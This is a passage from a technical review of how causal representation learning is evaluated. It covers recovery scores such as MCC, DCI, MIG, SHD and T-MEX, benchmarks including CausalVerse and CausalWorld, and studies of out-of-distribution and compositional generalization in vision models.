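Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log n, where H(pᵢ) = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ.

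The entropy H is zero if a coordinate matters for only one factor and highest if it matters equally for all of them, so Dᵢ runs from 1 down to 0. With two factors, a coordinate whose importance is split 90/10 scores only 0.53. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to coordinates with more total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, to check whether each factor is predicted from a single coordinate. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictors are, much like R².

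The mutual information gap (MIG) needs no trained predictor. The mutual information I between a factor and a coordinate is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For each factor, researchers find the two coordinates with the highest mutual information and take the difference:

MIG = (1/n) × Σⱼ [I(zⱼ; best coordinate) − I(zⱼ; second-best coordinate)] / H(zⱼ)

A MIG score of 1 means that one coordinate completely determines the factor and no other coordinate carries information about it. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) points out that MIG does not penalize a single coordinate for encoding several factors, which the disentanglement part of DCI can detect.

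Both scores expose the bad codes in the two examples. (The MIG value for the rotated code assumes normally distributed factors.)

| Code | MCC | Average R² | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Factors correlated at 0.9, first one copied twice | 0.95 | 0.91 | about 0 | 0 |

But MIG can also give a low score to a good code. Suppose that size and colour each have two equally common values, and that they match in 95% of images. A perfect code has one coordinate for each factor. The size coordinate carries 1 bit of information about size, and the colour coordinate carries 0.71 bits about size, so MIG is 0.29. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* criticises MIG for this reason.

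*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* found that MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed more closely than any other pair of scores on dSprites, where the factors are independent. This agreement did not hold when Träuble and colleagues correlated two factors and computed the standard scores for only those two. DCI tracked the entanglement, while the other scores, including MIG, showed a weak trend or none.

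DCI scores even a perfect code below 1 when one factor is a function of another, because a flexible predictor can use either coordinate to predict both. The problem is harder when several factors jointly determine another, as the two angles in Pendulum determine the shadow. Joshi and colleagues found that no current score reliably distinguishes an encoder that drops such a redundant factor from one that loses information.

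### Scoring the causal graph

A method that also estimates causal relations needs a score for its graph. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the arrows that one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one:

SHD = number of pairs {i, j} whose connection differs between the two graphs

A perfect structural Hamming distance (SHD) is 0. If the true graph is light → shadow ← pendulum, and the estimate reverses the arrow between pendulum and shadow and adds one from light to pendulum, SHD is 2, or 3 in implementations that count a reversed arrow as two errors. Many discovery methods output a strength for each possible arrow, so SHD also depends on the threshold above which an arrow counts.

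SHD is hard to interpret without a baseline when the true graph has few arrows. If the true graph has ten variables and five arrows, a predicted graph with no arrows has an SHD of 5, while one with all five true arrows and six false ones has an SHD of 6.

A learned graph can also match the true graph while connecting the wrong variables. Suppose z₂ = z₁ + noise, and the encoder outputs z₁ in one slot and z₁ + z₂ in the other. The second slot equals 2·z₁ + noise, so the correct graph over the slots still has one arrow, from the first to the second. SHD is 0 even though the second slot mixes two factors. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, found the same problem in a simulation and recommended reporting SHD only together with a score for the variables.

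### Small samples and the wrong number of coordinates

Joshi and colleagues also scored codes made of random numbers. With half as many coordinates as test samples, and as many factors as coordinates, MCC was about 0.83. R² stayed near zero because they evaluated the regression on held-out samples. MCC was high because the pairing step selects the largest chance correlations, which grow roughly with √(2 ln m / N) for m coordinates and N samples. This approximation gives 0.48 here, and the researchers attribute the difference to the very small samples. They advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one coordinate per ten samples, and suggest always reporting the score of a random code as well. Large synthetic datasets can avoid this inflation of MCC, but it matters for real data with few labels.

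MCC can also be too low if a code uses several coordinates for one factor. An encoder may store a viewing angle as its sine and cosine, both of which are needed to determine the angle. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, MCC was about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor and about 0.65 with ten, even though every factor was fully recoverable.

### Representations as measurements

Yao and colleagues propose treating a learned code as a set of measurements of the hidden causal variables, as a thermometer reading measures temperature. A measurement model specifies which true variables each part of the code should depend on. For example, a coordinate of the code measures size exclusively if it depends only on size.

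This can be tested even if size and colour are correlated. If a coordinate measures only size, then colour provides no further information about it once we know the size. Yao and colleagues run a statistical test of this kind for every pair of a true variable and a learned coordinate, each time holding the other true variables fixed. Their score, T-MEX, counts the errors:

T-MEX = number of pairs for which the expected and the detected dependence differ

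A score of zero is perfect, although a correct code may score slightly above zero because the tests sometimes give false positives. In the example where the encoder copied size into both slots, the second slot depends on size when it should depend on colour. With ideal tests, that counts as two errors out of four pairs, even though MCC is 0.95.

Yao and colleagues call a measurement model causally valid for a particular causal calculation if replacing the true variables with the learned coordinates leaves the answer unchanged. For example, if a thermometer's scale is distorted but keeps temperatures in the right order, a researcher could use it to compare patients with the same temperature, and so adjust for temperature as a common cause, but not to find out by how many degrees a drug lowers a fever. Even an entangled code can be valid, for instance if it mixes several common causes and the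 analysis adjusts for all of them together.

In a simulation, the researchers estimated the effect of one variable on another while using a learned code to adjust for a hidden common cause. A well-trained model had an average T-MEX of 0.12 and an R² of 0.998 for the common cause, while an undertrained model had a T-MEX of 1.18 and an R² of 0.67. When the researchers deliberately mixed other variables into the well-trained model's code, T-MEX rose to 2.00 but R² fell only to 0.94, so the contaminated code still looked good by R². The error in the estimated effect followed T-MEX closely. The well-trained code also predicted two variables it was supposed to exclude, with R² of 0.75 and 0.80, because they were related to the common cause.

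Joshi and colleagues nevertheless recommend R² for correlated factors. The two positions are compatible because R² reliably measures whether the code contains the information, though it cannot show whether the code separates the factors.

The second test used videos of ants from a randomised experiment. Models had to judge whether an ant was grooming, and T-MEX detected whether their judgements depended on the treatment even when the ants' true behaviour was the same. A model that missed more grooming among treated ants would distort the estimated effect of the treatment, however high its accuracy. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 models and compared those with an accuracy above 80%. Models with a T-MEX of 0 had smaller errors in the estimated effect than models with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure its size.

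T-MEX still requires samples with known values of the true variables, and its reliability depends on the statistical test. It also counts every detected dependence equally, so in a large enough sample, a trace of colour in the size coordinate counts as much as a thorough mixture of the two. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX did not fully satisfy any of their four requirements for a good score.

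### CausalVerse: recovery in realistic scenes

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery on much more realistic images and videos than those in the older datasets. The collection has 24 simulated scenes in four domains, each with between 3 and 129 latent variables.

| Domain | Scenes | Content | Source of the causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static images | 4 | a person in one of four indoor settings | invented by the researchers |
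| Physics | 4 with images, 6 with video | springs, refracted light, falling and colliding objects | physical laws |
| Robotics | 5 | robots in household and other indoor settings | physical laws |
| Traffic | 5 | vehicles and pedestrians in five simulated towns | social rules, such as stopping at red lights |

CausalVerse (2025) contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos, but the number of video frames is unclear. The abstract by Chen and colleagues in the NeurIPS proceedings gives 3 million, while the body of the paper and the project website give more than 300 million. The larger figure is more plausible. The videos last between 3 and 32 seconds, and 3 million frames would average only about 21 per video. With 300 million, the average is more than 2,000, which makes sense if the count includes several camera views.

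The simulator is open, so users can configure the causal process. They can halve gravity, change the distance cars keep from each other, or alter a spring's stiffness partway through a scene. This lets them create data that either satisfy or violate a method's assumptions.

In the main comparison, Chen and colleagues ran four CRL methods on three image scenes: a ball rolling up a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refracted by a liquid. They also trained a supervised model on the true factor values as a reference.

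| Method | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised reference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised result shows that the images contain the necessary information and that the network can extract it. Three CRL methods have a high R², so their codes also contain most of this information, but their low MCC means that the codes do not separate the factors. The theory behind Contrastive Learning and Multiview guarantees only the recovery of blocks of factors, so a low MCC does not contradict it.

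The scenes also violated the assumptions of the other two methods. Mechanism Sparsity assumes a sparse causal graph, but Chen and colleagues did not enforce sparsity. Sufficient Change finds the factors from differences between domains, and needs at least 2k + 1 domains if k factors vary between them. The scenes had only four views to use as domains, enough for one varying factor. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) report that every CRL method they tested failed on the light tunnel, which satisfies the core assumptions, so violated assumptions are not the only possible cause of failure.

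Exact physical laws make these scores harder to interpret. In the refraction scene, the angle of the incoming light and the refractive index of the liquid determine the angle of the refracted light, much as the two angles in Pendulum determine the shadow. MCC still requires a separate coordinate for the angle of the refracted light.

Results on video were worse. On scenes of a falling object and of a robot in a study, five methods designed for data that change over time reached MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25, with R² between 0.49 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues report no supervised reference for these scenes, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the CRL methods and how much from compressing the videos beforehand. Small objects may be part of the problem. Lead author Guangyi Chen calls object resolution a critical challenge in *Causality meets reality* (2025), an article from MBZUAI,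 where several of the researchers work.

Chen and colleagues then deliberately violated the assumptions of Sufficient Change, using the images of people. With only one indoor setting instead of four, the method had an MCC of 0.32, slightly worse than with all four, while the supervised model had 0.86. Wrong setting labels did more damage, lowering the R² of Sufficient Change to −6.77. A negative R² means that predictions are worse than always guessing the mean, and in this case the squared error was almost eight times the variance of the factors. The supervised model, which does not need the setting labels, had an R² of 0.69.

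They also made a new version of the spring scene, with 40,040 images and enough views to satisfy the assumption, and the MCC of Sufficient Change clearly improved on it. This is good evidence that the number of domains matters, although it comes from one method on one scene.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-made causal graphs may miss the complexity and ambiguity of real systems. The data also lack natural noise, such as variation between sensors, and the simulator limits how much visual detail they can show. They warn that models trained on these scenes may not work on real images.

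### Why a recovery score is not an OOD score

All the scores in this section need labels that real data usually lack. MCC, R², DCI, MIG and T-MEX require the true factor values, and SHD requires the true graph. People can label some factors in a photograph of a street, such as the number of cars, but a high score on these doesn't show whether the model recovered the others.

Even with complete labels, good recovery does not guarantee good OOD performance. A predictor can still rely on colour when the code has an MCC of 1, as in the red-and-blue benchmark. Because MCC is an average, it can also be high when the code lacks a factor the task needs. If an encoder recovers nine independent factors perfectly and omits the tenth, its MCC is about 0.9, but it is useless for a task that depends on the tenth.

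Conversely, a model with a mediocre MCC can be robust. A linear predictor can compute size exactly from the 45-degree code by adding the two coordinates and dividing by √2. If the correlation between size and colour changes, this formula still works as long as the encoder still works. For this task, the rotated code, with an MCC of 0.71, is as good as a perfectly disentangled one.

Researchers also often compute recovery scores on images from the same distribution as the training data, so the scores don't reflect an encoder's failures on unfamiliar images. The combined score of Sadeghi and Abd Almageed has the same limitation. One remedy is to compute a score on shifted data. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) does this with the informativeness part of DCI, measuring how well a code still predicts the true factors after the correlations between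 them change.

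## Tests that hold out factor values or combinations

An encoder can recover the factors from images like its training images and still fail on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can test for this by removing some factor values, or some combinations of values, from the training data and testing on what they removed. The renderer and its mixing function stay the same, so a model that had learned to invert the mixing function everywhere would pass.

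### Three ways to split a grid

Suppose an object's size and its horizontal position each run from 1 to 5, which gives 25 possible images. Here are three ways to train on 9 of them and test on the other 16:

| Split | Training images | Test images | What is new at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | size 1 at every position, and every size at position 1 | all others | only the pairing |
| Interpolation | sizes and positions 1, 3 and 5 | size or position is 2 or 4 | values between familiar ones |
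| Extrapolation | sizes and positions 1, 2 and 3 | size or position is 4 or 5 | values beyond familiar ones |

In the composition split, training covers every size and every position, but the two are dependent. A model can learn that any object away from position 1 has size 1, which is always true in training and false for every test image. The split creates this spurious correlation, since the designer can set size and position independently. These tests use no causal graph, so they are relevant to recovering factors but not causal relations.

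With more than two factors, tests of composition can differ greatly in difficulty. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how many factor values a test image shares with its closest training image. If the test image is a small blue cube and training includes small blue balls, the closest image shares two of the three values, and a model that has fused "small and blue" into one feature can still pass. If training has no small cubes, blue cubes or small blue objects, the closest image shares only one value, and the model has to have separated all three factors. If no training image shares any of the values, the test becomes one of extrapolation.

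### Where the shift falls

Dittadi and colleagues distinguish held-out values that are new to the whole model from those that are new to only part of it. Suppose researchers train an encoder on images of red and blue cubes, freeze it, and then train a downstream predictor on the red cubes only. Testing on blue cubes is an OOD1 shift, because the encoder was trained on blue cubes but the predictor was not. Green cubes would be an OOD2 shift, because neither part was trained on them.

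Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, calls the distinction between OOD1 and OOD2 crucial and often overlooked. OOD1 tests whether the structure of the code helps a predictor. OOD2 also tests the encoder, which is a deep network and may produce a wrong code for an unfamiliar image. In practice, a hospital that has scans from many machines but diagnoses for only one faces an OOD1 shift when it applies its predictor to scans from the other machines. It faces an OOD2 shift when it buys a new machine.

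### Seventeen approaches on four datasets

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models to read the factor values from an image (*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, 2021). They removed the test images from the encoder's training data too, so these are OOD2 tests.

The researchers compared 17 approaches. Four first train an encoder to turn images into a code: the unsupervised β-VAE and three methods that train on pairs of related images. They then froze each encoder and trained a small network to predict the factors from the code. Another ten approaches are supervised networks trained from scratch, some with built-in handling of rotation or position. The last three are networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned.

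Three of the datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D and the photographs in MPI3D. The fourth, CelebGlow, was new. It contains 216,000 images from a generative network, showing each of 1,000 faces in every combination of six levels of smiling, six of age and six of blondness.

The splits hold out values of several factors at once. For extrapolation on dSprites, the researchers removed the top two of 6 sizes, the last 8 of 40 orientations and the last 7 of 32 positions along each axis. That leaves 4/6 × 32/40 × 25/32 × 25/32, or about 33%, of the images for training. (A table in their appendix appears to swap the training and test shares.)

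They scored predictions by R², measured against each factor's variance in the full dataset. The table below gives the median score of the 17 approaches, calculated from their published scores, with the best approach in brackets.

| Dataset | Random split | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.87 (0.96) | 0.33 (0.68) | 0.82 (0.86) | 0.57 (0.67) |
| Shapes3D | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.46 (0.68) |
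| CelebGlow | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.87 (0.96) | 0.49 (0.66) |
| MPI3D photographs | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.23 (0.72) | 0.09 (0.54) |

The random split on dSprites is imperfect because some shapes look the same after a rotation. When the researchers restricted the orientations to less than 90 degrees, most approaches scored close to 1 on the random split, but scores still dropped sharply on the other splits.

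No approach did well on every split, and the dataset mattered at least as much as the approach. Almost any network could recombine factors on Shapes3D, but none did so reliably on MPI3D. MPI3D's use of photographs doesn't seem to explain the difference, because scores on a simulated version were similar, with a median of 0.23 for composition. Schott and colleagues suspect that the layout of the scenes is responsible. In Shapes3D, the floor, the wall and the object are always in roughly the same place, so a network can read a colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, it has to find the tip of the robot arm first.

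Pretraining a ResNet-50, a standard image network, raised its extrapolation score on the MPI3D photographs from 0.22 to 0.54, but its composition score went from 0.26 to 0.24. On the simulated version of MPI3D, pretraining did not improve extrapolation.

### How the models fail

The average scores do not show which factors the models get wrong, so Schott and colleagues ran a separate test in which only one factor at a time took a value not seen in training. The models predicted the other factors almost as accurately as on a random split, although with more variation, and most of the error came from the factor with the unseen value. The researchers call the models "fairly modular" in this sense, which concerns only the models' outputs.

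This probably explains why extrapolation looks easier than composition on dSprites. An average extrapolation test image has only about 1.4 of its five factors out of range, and the factors still in range, which models can predict, raise the score.

For the factor that is out of range, the models tend to predict a value inside the training range. Schott and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

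Suppose training covers positions 1 to 3, with a mean of 2, and a test object is at position 5. A model that predicts 3 has a ratio of (3 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 1/3. Most of the observed ratios were between 0 and 1, so most predictions fell between the training mean and the true value. Different architectures also made similar mistakes. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, their predictions for out-of-range factors correlated with each other at 0.57 or more, and correlated negatively with the true values. Averaging their predictions would therefore not help much.

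Disentangled codes did not solve the problem. On the MPI3D composition split, the four approaches that learn a code first had R² scores between −0.17 and 0.11, compared with 0.35 for a supervised convolutional network. Among models from those four approaches, higher DCI disentanglement scores tended to accompany higher R² (correlation 0.63), but the strength of the correlation varied between datasets and splits.

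The researchers also gave the small prediction network the true factor values in place of a learned code, sometimes with their signs flipped. It scored above 0.99 on every split of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. The predictor can therefore handle all the held-out values if the code is right, so the failure lies in the encoder. The control did not test codes that are curved or mixed versions of the factors, which many identifiability theorems allow. Schott and colleagues point out that these theorems guarantee recovery only on the training distribution, so a method can achieve what its theorem guarantees and still fail here.

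### A million images of a robot finger

Dittadi and colleagues varied where the distribution shift occurs. Their simulated dataset has one million 128 × 128-pixel images of a robot finger and a cube on a bowl-shaped stage. The seven factors are the finger's three joint angles and the cube's colour, rotation and two position coordinates. About 1.5 billion scenes are possible, so the dataset contains less than 0.1% of them. The researchers also took 1,809 photographs of the real robot from the same viewpoint and recorded the same seven factors.

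The 1,080 models were β-VAEs in 108 configurations with ten random seeds each. The configurations differed in whether training used image pairs, how strongly the code was regularised, how many coordinates the code had, and whether the researchers added noise to the input images. They trained every encoder on eight cube colours and held out four others.

The researchers then froze the encoders and trained separate predictors for each factor except colour, using both gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks. They scaled each factor to run from 0 to 1 and measured the mean absolute error. The tests therefore show whether a new colour makes the other factors harder to predict.

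| Test | Predictor's training colours | Test images | Link between disentanglement and low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD1-A | red | the encoder's other 7 colours | strong for trees, mild for networks |
| OOD1-B | 4 colours at one end of the hue scale | 4 at the other end | strong for trees, mild for networks |
| OOD1-C | 4 colours, alternating along the scale | the 4 in between | strong for trees, mild for networks |
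| OOD2-A | all 8 | 4 colours new to the encoder | weaker for trees, none for networks |
| OOD2-B | all 8 | photographs of the real robot | minor at best |

Dittadi and colleagues call disentanglement a good predictor of OOD performance in their abstract. That holds for the three OOD1 tests, where highly disentangled models also had very low errors in absolute terms. The main exception was the neural network trained on one colour, which seemed to overfit.

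Decision trees gain more from disentanglement than neural networks do because they cannot easily combine coordinates to undo mixing. Suppose the 45-degree code from the previous section is applied to the cube's position and colour, so that one coordinate holds their scaled sum and the other their scaled difference. A neural network can add the two coordinates to recover the position for every colour, including colours missing from the predictor's training data. A decision tree can only compare one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so it has to approximate the addition with many small steps, which fit only the pairs of coordinate values that occur in training. A new colour produces an unfamiliar pair, and the prediction goes wrong. If the code is disentangled, the tree can use the position coordinate alone, and a new colour doesn't affect the prediction.

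Networks can undo entanglement in the code, but they do not always find the combination that works for new colours. Dittadi reports that networks reliably reached a low OOD1 error when the code was perfectly disentangled, but that their errors varied widely otherwise. Partial disentanglement seems to help networks little.

When the cube had a colour the encoder had not seen, even perfectly disentangled models often got its rotation wrong, especially for yellow cubes. Rotation changes fewer pixels than any other factor in these images. This is an exception to the finding that other factors stay readable when one is out of range, and it suggests that factors that change few pixels may be the first to be misread.

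Adding noise to the training images helped much more than disentanglement in the OOD2 tests and made no difference in the OOD1 tests, as expected if noise makes the encoder more robust. With noise, predictors trained only on simulated images located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% on each axis. However, part of the noise was broad patches of light and dark that the researchers designed by eye to resemble the lighting in the real images. These patches gave the encoder some information about the target domain, so the result may not carry over to an unanticipated shift. Dittadi and colleagues went on to use some of these encoders for control policies, covered in a later section.

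### Why the conclusions seemed to conflict

Montero and colleagues were more pessimistic about disentanglement in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) and *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). They removed combinations of two factors from the training data but kept every individual value. According to Camposampiero and colleagues, more disentangled models did not necessarily recombine factors better. Schott and colleagues report that the 2021 study used dSprites and Shapes3D and judged unsupervised models by how they reconstructed images. A model can fail this test because its encoder gives the wrong code or because its decoder draws the right code incorrectly.

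By 2022, one study had found that disentanglement predicted OOD performance, while others had found that it hardly helped. This conflict mostly disappears once we account for which part of the model faced the shift. In the OOD1 tests of Dittadi and colleagues, the encoder had trained on all the test colours, so only the predictor had to generalise. Montero and colleagues and Schott and colleagues withheld the test combinations from the encoder as well. The benefit of disentanglement also shrank in Dittadi and colleagues' OOD2 tests, which is consistent with those results.

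Some of the remaining differences come from the dataset. The entangled model that redrew unseen combinations correctly for Träuble and colleagues had trained on Shapes3D, where most networks recombine factors easily. Camposampiero and colleagues also confirm Montero and colleagues' observation that some pairs of factors, such as shape and size, are consistently harder to recombine than others.

For CRL, this means a disentangled code can make a predictor more robust as long as the encoder still works, but disentanglement does little to keep the encoder working. The argument that a model needs to adjust only a few parts after a change depends on having a working encoder.

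### When recombination can be proved

Under some assumptions, success on unseen combinations follows mathematically. Wiedemer and colleagues published sufficient conditions in 2023. The simplest case to explain is one in which each factor makes its own additive contribution to the image:

x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

Suppose z₁ is the colour of a wall and z₂ the colour of a floor, and each affects only its own pixels. Then the image of an unseen pair follows from three others. For wall colour 3 and floor colour 4,

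f(3, 4) = f(3, 1) + f(1, 4) − f(1, 1).

With five colours each, the nine training images in the composition split above determine all 25. If we draw a line between a wall colour and a floor colour whenever they share a training image, every colour must be reachable from every other along these lines. This takes at least 2n − 1 combinations for two factors with n values each. Including every value once isn't enough. If wall colour 1 appears only with floor colour 1, wall colour 2 only with floor colour 2, and so on, we cannot tell from the data which part of the image belongs to which factor.

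Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, work with a broader class of images. They group the factors into concepts, such as an object and its background, and allow limited interaction between them:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + … + f_K(z_K) + a polynomial of degree at most n in all the factors

At n = 1 this class reduces to the additive case. Brady and colleagues describe the class as the largest for which anyone had proved that recombination is possible. The guarantee requires that the true image generator belongs to this class, that each concept value occurs in the training data, that the model has recovered the concepts on that data, and that the model keeps the same form on unseen combinations.

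Real scenes easily violate these conditions. If one object hides another, the image is not the sum of their separate contributions. The size and position of a single object also interact strongly, because adding a picture of "large" to a picture of "on the right" does not give a large object on the right. This may explain part of the gap between datasets that Schott and colleagues found. Their composition split on Shapes3D mostly holds out combinations of floor, wall and object colours, which largely affect separate pixels. On MPI3D it holds out combinations of the robot arm's two axes of movement, which jointly determine where the object appears.

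The same theory suggests one reason encoders fail. A designer can build the required form into a decoder, for example by penalising any interaction between the contributions of two concepts. Brady and colleagues prove that the corresponding constraint on an encoder depends on the geometry of the set of possible images. That geometry is unknown for unseen combinations, so the designer doesn't know which constraint to enforce.

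One approach is to learn a decoder and invert it. The model searches for the code whose decoded image best matches an unfamiliar image. Alternatively, the decoder can generate images of new combinations to train the encoder. In experiments on photorealistic images from a simulator, encoders trained from scratch generally did poorly on unseen combinations and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. The decoder-based methods improved significantly without extra data. We do not yet know how well the approach works when real images violate the assumed form.

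### Does more data help?

The studies from 2020 to 2022 mostly used small networks and datasets, so they left open whether larger ones would solve the problem. Later work suggests that adding new combinations to the training data helps a lot, and much more than adding images of the same combinations.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks from scratch to recognise two concepts, such as shape and colour. Each concept had n values, and each value appeared in k training combinations. With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy on familiar combinations was close to 100%, but accuracy on handwritten digits fell by about 78% when a digit appeared in a colour it had not been paired with in training.

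With four times as many training images, accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60–80%. However, this experiment used k = 1, so each shape appeared in only one colour. As in the red-and-blue benchmark, no amount of such data could separate shape from colour. The result shows that more data can't replace missing combinations, but it doesn't show how much more data helps when each shape appears in several colours but not all.

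*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports on diffusion models trained on a fraction of all factor combinations, with every individual value included. Covering more combinations helped more than adding images per combination.

Coverage also had a large effect in the experiments by Uselis and colleagues. Accuracy on unseen combinations was close to chance when training included less than about 10% of all combinations, typically 60–80% when it included 25% to 75%, and above 90% on most datasets when it included more than 75%. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its test accuracy. A network that needs to train on three quarters of all combinations also has limited practical value, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors.

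The networks' internal codes changed as coverage grew. At high coverage they became approximately linearly factored, meaning that the code of an image is a sum of one vector per concept value:

code(red cube) ≈ vector(red) + vector(cube)

Uselis and colleagues prove that if this holds exactly and the vectors are linearly independent apart from a shared offset, two training combinations per value are enough for a linear predictor to classify all the others correctly. In networks trained from scratch, though, this structure appeared only after training on most of the combinations. The result is therefore useful mainly for networks that have already been trained on most of the combinations, which might happen during pretraining.

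### What pretraining has changed

Uselis and colleagues tested this with frozen features from DINO and CLIP, two families of image encoders pretrained on very large datasets. With two combinations per value, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept in every dataset. CLIP was better with colours and DINOv2 with shapes. Every pretrained encoder did better than a network trained from scratch, and all of them improved when the predictor's training data covered more combinations. None reached the perfect accuracy that the theorem guarantees for ideal codes.

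A year later, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) showed in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that this structure is also necessary in an idealised setting. Each concept has two values, and a linear predictor must classify every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it used. A permitted set can contain just over half of all combinations, or as few as one starting combination plus one variant per concept. The authors prove that the code must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changes to different concepts must move the code in perpendicular directions. Intuitively, if turning red moved the code in a different direction for cubes than for balls, a predictor trained on cubes would draw a different boundary from one trained on balls.

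This condition is weaker than disentanglement. The 45-degree code has an MCC of only 0.71, but it satisfies the condition because size and colour move the code in perpendicular directions. A model can therefore recombine factors perfectly without giving each one its own coordinate, as long as the predictor can take weighted sums.

Current encoders partly meet the condition. A sum of concept vectors explained 40–60% of the variation in their codes, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Encoders with more additive codes were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This is a correlation across existing models, so it does not show that making an encoder's code more additive would improve the encoder's accuracy.

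Other evidence on pretraining is less favourable. Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets and found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned generally recombined factors worse than networks trained from scratch. The studies differ in the pretraining data, the size of the networks and whether the encoder stayed frozen, and nobody has yet separated their effects. Freezing alone is unlikely to explain the conflicting results, because Schott and colleagues got worse results when they trained only the last layer of their ImageNet networks.

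The same experiments confirm that the distance between training and test combinations matters. No model could extrapolate to unseen values. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were almost perfect when test images shared two or more factor values with a training image, but did poorly when the images shared only one. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) similarly tests image generators separately on combinations that differ from the nearest training combination in one factor and on those that differ in two.

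Full supervision did not remove the difficulty either. Camposampiero and colleagues trained all their models with labels for every relevant factor, but a ResNet-18 still got all factors right in only 42% of the hardest MPI3D test images. Using a separate network for each factor raised this to 71%, but required up to seven times as many parameters. Separating only the first layer reached 54% with at most 16% more parameters. This is good evidence for keeping factors separate inside the network, though the designer has to know and label the factors.

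Large pretrained encoders also make it harder to tell what a test measures. In the older studies, researchers knew exactly which combinations were in the encoder's training data. They usually do not know this for an encoder trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective–noun pairs in LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images, and found that most pairs never occur, including plausible ones such as "melted apple". A combination missing from the predictor's training data may therefore be present in the encoder's (an OOD1 test) or missing from both (an OOD2 test), and the same accuracy could come from either.

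## Tests with robots, actions and interventions

If a robot's estimate of a cube's position is wrong, its finger misses the cube and the task fails, whereas a wrong estimate of a factor in image labelling only lowers accuracy somewhat. Errors also build up, because each action changes what the robot observes next. But an error affects the result only if the task depends on that factor, so a robot can push a cube to the right place even if its estimate of the cube's colour is wrong.

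A robot that moves a cube intervenes on the cube's position, so its records contain both passive observations and the effects of interventions.

Most of the tests below use reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent observes a scene, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that the agent collects more reward per episode, or attempt at the task. One benchmark instead tests whether a model can identify an action from the scene before and after it.

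### CausalWorld: one robot and many blocks

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) simulates a three-fingered robot that has to fill a goal shape with blocks. The simulation copies a real robot, the TriFinger, which a laboratory can build for about $5,000. The score for every task is the fraction of the goal shape that the blocks fill.

The benchmark has eight families of tasks. In the four simplest, the robot pushes a block across the floor, lifts one, carries one over a barrier, or stacks two. In the other four, it builds towers, builds looser stacks, builds stacks for which the goal specifies only the bottom and top layers, or recreates heaps that the simulator made by dropping blocks.

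An experimenter can intervene on nearly every variable in the simulation. Each variable has a range A, meant for training, and a range B, meant for OOD evaluation. These are some of them:

| Variable | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity (m/s²) | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Block edge (cm) | 5.5 to 7.5 | 7.5 to 9.5 |
| Block mass (g) | 15 to 45 | 45 to 100 |
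| Each colour channel | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Block's starting distance from the centre (cm) | 0 to 11 | 11 to 15 |
| Goal height when lifting (cm) | 8 to 20 | 20 to 25 |

The two ranges touch but do not overlap, so range B tests extrapolation. An experimenter can find out which change makes a policy fail by drawing one variable from B and all the others from A.

Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents on the four simplest tasks, using three standard RL algorithms, three training schedules and five random seeds. The first schedule varied nothing between episodes, the second varied the goal's position and orientation, and the third varied every variable at once within range A. The agents needed a hand-designed reward that guided them towards the block, because none succeeded with the fill score alone.

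With enough training, agents learned the three tasks that involve a single block, but none stacked two blocks. Their scores on the stacking task stayed below 0.5 because they only pushed the lower block into place.

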